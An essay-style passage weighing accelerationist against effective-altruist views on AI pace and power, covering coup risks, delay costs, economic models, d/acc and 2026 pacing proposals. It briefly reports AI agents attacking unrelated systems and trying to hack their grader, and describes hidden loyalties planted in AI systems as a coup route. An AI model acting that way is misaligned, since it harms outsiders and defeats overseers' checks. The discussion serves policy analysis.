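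Accelerationists can fairly take this as evidence that governments abuse control over technology, or at least use it carelessly. It is weaker evidence against the kind of regulation that many effective altruists want, because the administration relied on an existing export law and had no published standard. An accelerationist might reply that a proper licensing office would give the next president who wanted to punish a company an even better tool. That risk is a good reason to give the courts a large role in any licensing law.

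Rivalry between companies did little to restrain the government. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, after a dispute over the terms for military use of the company's AI. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract with the department a day after the government moved against Anthropic. When companies compete for the same customer, a government can use one to put pressure on another.

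### Effective altruists against centralisation

Some of the most detailed warnings about concentrated power in AI come from organisations close to EA. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in April 2025, starts from the fact that dictators have always needed other people's help. Soldiers and officials can refuse, as some Soviet troops did when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in 1991. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

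The report describes three routes to a coup: a leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him, someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust, or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves. It recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and give several parties access to the most powerful capabilities. Verdon wants checks of this kind, though rules and inspectors, as well as competition, would support these.

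An earlier Forethought paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), examines whether to merge the leading laboratories into a single project. A merger might reduce racing between Western companies and make the technology easier to protect from theft, though the paper treats both benefits as uncertain. A merger would also remove the rivals that could resist an abuse of power, and the paper tentatively concludes that centralising would probably be a mistake. MacAskill's essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists the concentration of human power among the neglected problems the movement should take on.

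A toy model shows why neither one project nor a great many is obviously safest. Suppose each project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that someone uses AI to seize power is 10% divided by the number of projects, n. The total risk is roughly

n × 1% + 10% / n

This gives 11% for one project, about 6% for three and 11% again for ten. If better safety work cut each project's chance of catastrophe to 0.1%, the safest number would rise from three to ten. The percentages are invented, and the model leaves out that racing may make every project more careless. But it suggests that progress on safety would make the world of many competitors that accelerationists prefer less dangerous.

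## Speed, safety and direction: the dispute over AI

Accelerationists don't want companies to wait for safety research. They would let competition set the pace of development, without licences or moratoriums, and let anyone build on openly available models. Many effective altruists want developers to hold back stronger models until researchers know how to control them, and want rules that bind every developer.

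### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that become more common with age. If AI could eventually prevent half of all deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths.

Some people who want AI development to slow down expect equally large benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants companies to improve their models more slowly.

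Accelerationists think these benefits come with little risk. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen argued that AI has no drives inherited from evolution, and that expecting it to decide to kill people is a "category error". Verdon relies more on competition. If customers choose the AI systems that serve them best, unreliable designs will lose money and disappear. Nobody knows beforehand which design is safest, so on this view companies should try many, and a regulator who halts development may leave everyone stuck with a bad design.

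Competition helps less when a fault harms outsiders instead of customers, as happened in 2026 in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. By Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But the agents did this without any drives inherited from evolution, so the lack of such drives is little reassurance.

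Even someone who cares only about people alive today has to weigh delay against extinction. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. That is as many as 2.7 years of delay would cost if AI could prevent half of all deaths. A one-year slowdown that cut the risk by a full percentage point would therefore save more lives than it cost, but one that cut it by a tenth of a point would not. (This counts every death equally, although people who die of old age lose fewer years than most victims of a catastrophe would, unless AI can also extend their lives.)

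Slowing the development of new AI models would also delay new medicines by less than it would delay the models, because drug companies could keep using existing AI and much of the time needed to develop a drug is spent on patient trials.

### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument for putting safety ahead of speed begins with an estimate of how many lives are lost by delaying space settlement. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers the cluster of galaxies around our own, which contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Each century of delay in settling the cluster therefore loses about 10²³ potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second. Bostrom estimates that the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second if people could live as computer simulations.

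Extinction would lose all of them. A simplified version of his comparison is

value of the future = p × (T − d)

where p is the chance that humanity survives to settle the stars, T is how many years the stars will remain usable, and d is the delay in years. Raising p by a small amount Δp makes up for a delay of

d = Δp × T / (p + Δp)

If civilization could last a billion years and is almost certain to survive, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would justify delaying technological development by up to about 10 million years. If its chance of survival is only 50%, the same increase would justify a delay of nearly 20 million years. Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should simply "minimize existential risk".

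The argument assumes that the absence of a happy life is a loss, even though nobody exists to suffer it, and that each life counts in full, however many others there are and however far in the future it is. Bostrom says the conclusion would still hold with some discounting for time or numbers, but it requires that civilisation can be expected to last a very long time. For someone who expects it to last only another 1,000 years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about ten years of delay, and for someone who expects a century, about one year.

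Bostrom's calculation shows how much a reduction in risk would be worth, but not whether slowing AI down would reduce the risk. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year pause loses about a billionth of it, so the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by slightly more than one in a billion. But if the pause raised the risk by even that much, perhaps by letting a careless developer take the lead, it would do more harm than good by the same calculation. According to an entry on the EA Forum, some effective altruists have thought that faster development was itself the best way to improve the distant future, while others replied that where humanity ends up matters more than how fast it gets there.

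The paper also contains an argument for speed. Some utilitarians hold a "person-affecting" view. They think we owe something to people who exist or will exist, but have no reason to create extra happy people. On this view, extinction in 2003 would have been bad mainly because it would have cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom thought there was at least a 1% chance that technology would let some people already alive live for an extremely long time. Someone who holds this view should want that technology to arrive before those people die, and has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the near-certainty of death from old age.

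He developed this second argument in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many of its assumptions, people alive today would do best to develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. An accelerationist who accepts the case for fast development still has to explain who would enforce the pause.

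### Growth and risk in three economic models

Economists have tried to weigh growth against catastrophe more precisely. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones of Stanford imagines an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the income it has gained. It should keep the AI running until

v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. Since g/δ is 10, society should stop when v reaches 10.

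How soon that happens depends mostly on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, with about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses value somewhat faster, with wellbeing depending on −1/income instead of the logarithm of income, society should stop after four and a half years. Incomes would rise 57%, with about a 4% chance of extinction. In that case, even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

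Longer lives change the answer, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. Someone who could live 80 more years instead of 40 might accept a chance of death as high as 50%. Jones's model therefore supports Andreessen's appeal to medicine more than his appeal to abundance. But the simple version treats the risk δ as fixed, so society can't wait for the AI to become safer. In a 2025 paper, Jones let society pay to reduce the risk and concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be worthwhile even for people who cared nothing for future generations.

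*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell, presents a model in which faster growth can reduce the total risk of existential catastrophe, a conclusion accelerationists should like. The yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is and on how much consumption society gives up for safety. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. If a stage carries a 1% yearly risk, the total risk is about 18% over 20 years but under 10% over ten. Richer societies are also willing to spend more on safety, so the yearly risk may rise at first and then fall, and faster growth makes that fall come sooner.

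This argument works if the danger comes from having a technology, as with a stockpile of nuclear weapons. If the danger comes from inventing it, moving faster brings the same risks sooner without changing the total. If haste makes each invention riskier by leaving less time for testing, faster growth raises the total. Aschenbrenner and Trammell recognise this exception, and it seems to fit AI fairly well, since Amodei's main worry is that models are improving faster than researchers can learn to control them. The safer period also arrives only if society chooses to give up consumption for it, so accelerationists can't rely on it while opposing every rule that would restrict consumption for the sake of safety.

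Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), study how quickly firms should adopt a new technology once it has been invented. In their model of many industries, the new technology is more productive than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe. For example, if people initially think there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would have a 10% chance of revealing itself each year, then after ten years without a disaster the chance that it is dangerous falls to 13%. Industries that should have waited at first may then be right to adopt it.

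In this model, it is best to adopt a new technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because its benefits will still be available later and a mistake would do more harm. Firms that don't pay for all the damage adopt it too soon. A single rule for every industry helps but usually isn't enough, because some industries could do much more damage than others.

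The case for waiting depends on people learning about the danger as time passes, whether or not they use the technology much. Accelerationists could answer that engineers learn mostly by building and using things, so a pause teaches them little. Amodei agrees that a pause would have taught little in 2023. He writes that studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal. If he is right, researchers can keep learning from existing models during a pause in building stronger ones.

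### Differential technology development

These three models treat technology as one quantity that grows faster or slower. In 2002 Bostrom suggested influencing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones, which he called differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) divided the protective technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies make something less dangerous, such as a lock that prevents a missile from being launched by accident. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from harm. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, such as solar panels that replace a coal plant.

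Defensive acceleration (d/acc) adds a concern about power. Vitalik Buterin says the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He thinks freedom is easier to maintain where defence is easier than attack, because people don't need a powerful protector. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people resist larger neighbours. In his 2023 essay he recommends technologies such as air cleaning to reduce the spread of infections indoors, more secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He doubts that profit alone will produce enough of them. Cleaner air in a restaurant, like a vaccine, also protects people who pay nothing for it.

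Buterin thinks ten years of delay would be extremely harmful, and points out that the gains in life expectancy over the past century far outweigh even the deaths caused by the world wars. But when he asked people on three social platforms whether they would rather have a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years, they overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever monopolist he named. The result surprised him. Respondents to online polls aren't typical of the public, but their answers suggest that people who distrust concentrated power don't always want faster progress.

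Buterin's later essays are about what to do if AI advances before the defences are ready. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he preferred to start with legal liability. If that proved too weak, he was willing to consider a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from three international bodies, which could authorise every chip or none, so they could not favour friends or punish enemies. Giving them the power to stop everyone is still a surprising proposal from someone so committed to decentralisation. In July 2025 he was more hopeful. He argued that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone, gave attackers superhuman technology but left defenders with little better than today's.

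Buterin and Verdon debated their positions in March 2026 on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes e/acc as pushing progress as quickly as possible, and d/acc as accelerating more carefully so that power doesn't become concentrated and people don't lose control. Both discussed open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own devices. On these subjects, Verdon has more in common with Buterin than with most advocates of AI safety. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a repost of the episode, presents the dispute as one over whether AI progress "can or should be steered".

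### The accelerationist reply

An accelerationist can object that somebody has to decide which technologies are defensive. AI that finds flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and a government may call mass surveillance a defence. Whoever hands out the money will know less than the inventors and will attract lobbyists. It might be better to speed up everything, defences included, put powerful AI in everyone's hands and rely on Verdon's adversarial equilibrium.

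If attackers and defenders have equally powerful AI, safety depends on which side it helps more. An attacker often needs only one weak point, so the defender has to protect all of them. If a hospital's network has 100 possible entry points, and each has an independent 99% chance of resisting an attack, the chance that all of them hold is 37%. If AI helps the hospital raise each point's chance to 99.99%, the chance that all of them hold rises to 99%. But attackers may get the same AI before the hospital has used it. Giving hospitals early access would let them use it first without stopping anyone from developing AI.

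The accelerationists' objection is stronger against bans than against subsidies. Banning a useful technology by mistake deprives everyone of it, while subsidising a useless air filter only wastes money. A government can also offer a prize or a purchase commitment for cleaner indoor air and let companies find the best method. Subsidies may not be enough, though, if AI becomes dangerous before the defences improve, as Buterin acknowledges with his soft pause.

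### Anthropic's six-week delay

By 2026, many people in the industry doubted that competition would set a safe pace. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research.

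*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had slowed down on its own, at least a little. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely its aims match what its developers intend. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

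Anthropic's six-week halt to one training run may have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic carried on with its research during the halt, so a model that starts training in January can use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime.

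In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. The rule is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the rule would delay superintelligence, so the two sets of results below aren't independent.

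| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, his proposals would add much less time than that.

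Competition didn't stop Anthropic from slowing down, and investors didn't seem to mind. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) says in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors might have reacted worse to a more expensive delay. The episode shows that a leading company can slow down a little, but doing so doesn't gain much time.

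Amodei also thinks competition can spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety measures, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the measure. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Accelerationists should find this mechanism appealing, since nobody has to order the rivals to improve.

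His evidence comes from his own company. The strategy works best for the company in the lead, but he acknowledges that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a poor deal because it encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the person calling for a slower race is the one winning it. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself.

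The AI Futures Project wants governments to go much further. It thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks fail and China is determined to race ahead, it would have America resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. An agreement could provide far more time for safety work than any company could alone, but it would need inspectors with enough power to catch cheats, and accelerationists fear giving anyone that kind of authority.

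### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI suggested that companies slow down together. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. An accelerationist could agree with that, but Altman and Brockman also want companies to accept limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed those of people, and to raise the limits only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that moves only after a company passes a test can still hold the company back, though this depends on who sets the test.

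A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity has remained useful even as models have become too capable for many other tests.

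In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward it for good results. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 for capability, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

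A limit on pretraining would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which can create its own safety problems. They could also use the time to find better training methods, which a limit on computing power would not cover either. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

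Accelerationists have warned about this problem. When a regulator restricts what it can measure, companies switch to other ways they know to reach the same result. But Kaplan wants to keep the limit and fix it, and a regulator could combine several measures with tests of what each finished model can do.

OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that competitors could use, although no government had ordered them to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that the need for common safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of giving rivals a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. But sharing a measurement is much easier than keeping a promise to stop. A company that stops alone may lose customers, and rivals that agree to hold back products may break competition law. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will therefore need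 government support.

### The three-month gap

Any limit on the leading companies also has to account for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by skill, and in October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

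If leading companies stopped for longer than that and open developers kept their pace, open models would overtake theirs. Safeguards on closed models would also lose much of their value after a few months, because people could get similar abilities from an open model and remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. A rule that covered only a few American companies could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably couldn't prevent it without chip controls or an agreement with China.

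Open models have stayed close behind the leaders, as Verdon hoped, and accelerationists can take some comfort from that. But such close competition also gives society very little time to correct a mistake. If a leading company found that its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon, it might have only months to warn governments before an open model could do the same.

Supporters of d/acc can use the gap to give defenders a head start. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals, and its developer gives the software's maintainers access three months before attackers have anything as good. If the maintainers fix 2% of the remaining flaws each day, about 16% will be left after 90 days, compared with 55% if they have only a 30-day lead.

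Open developers may slow down if the leaders do, because they learn from the leaders' published research and can train their models on the leaders' outputs. They also need large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. A three-month gap measured while everyone is racing therefore doesn't show how quickly open models would catch up if the leaders stopped.
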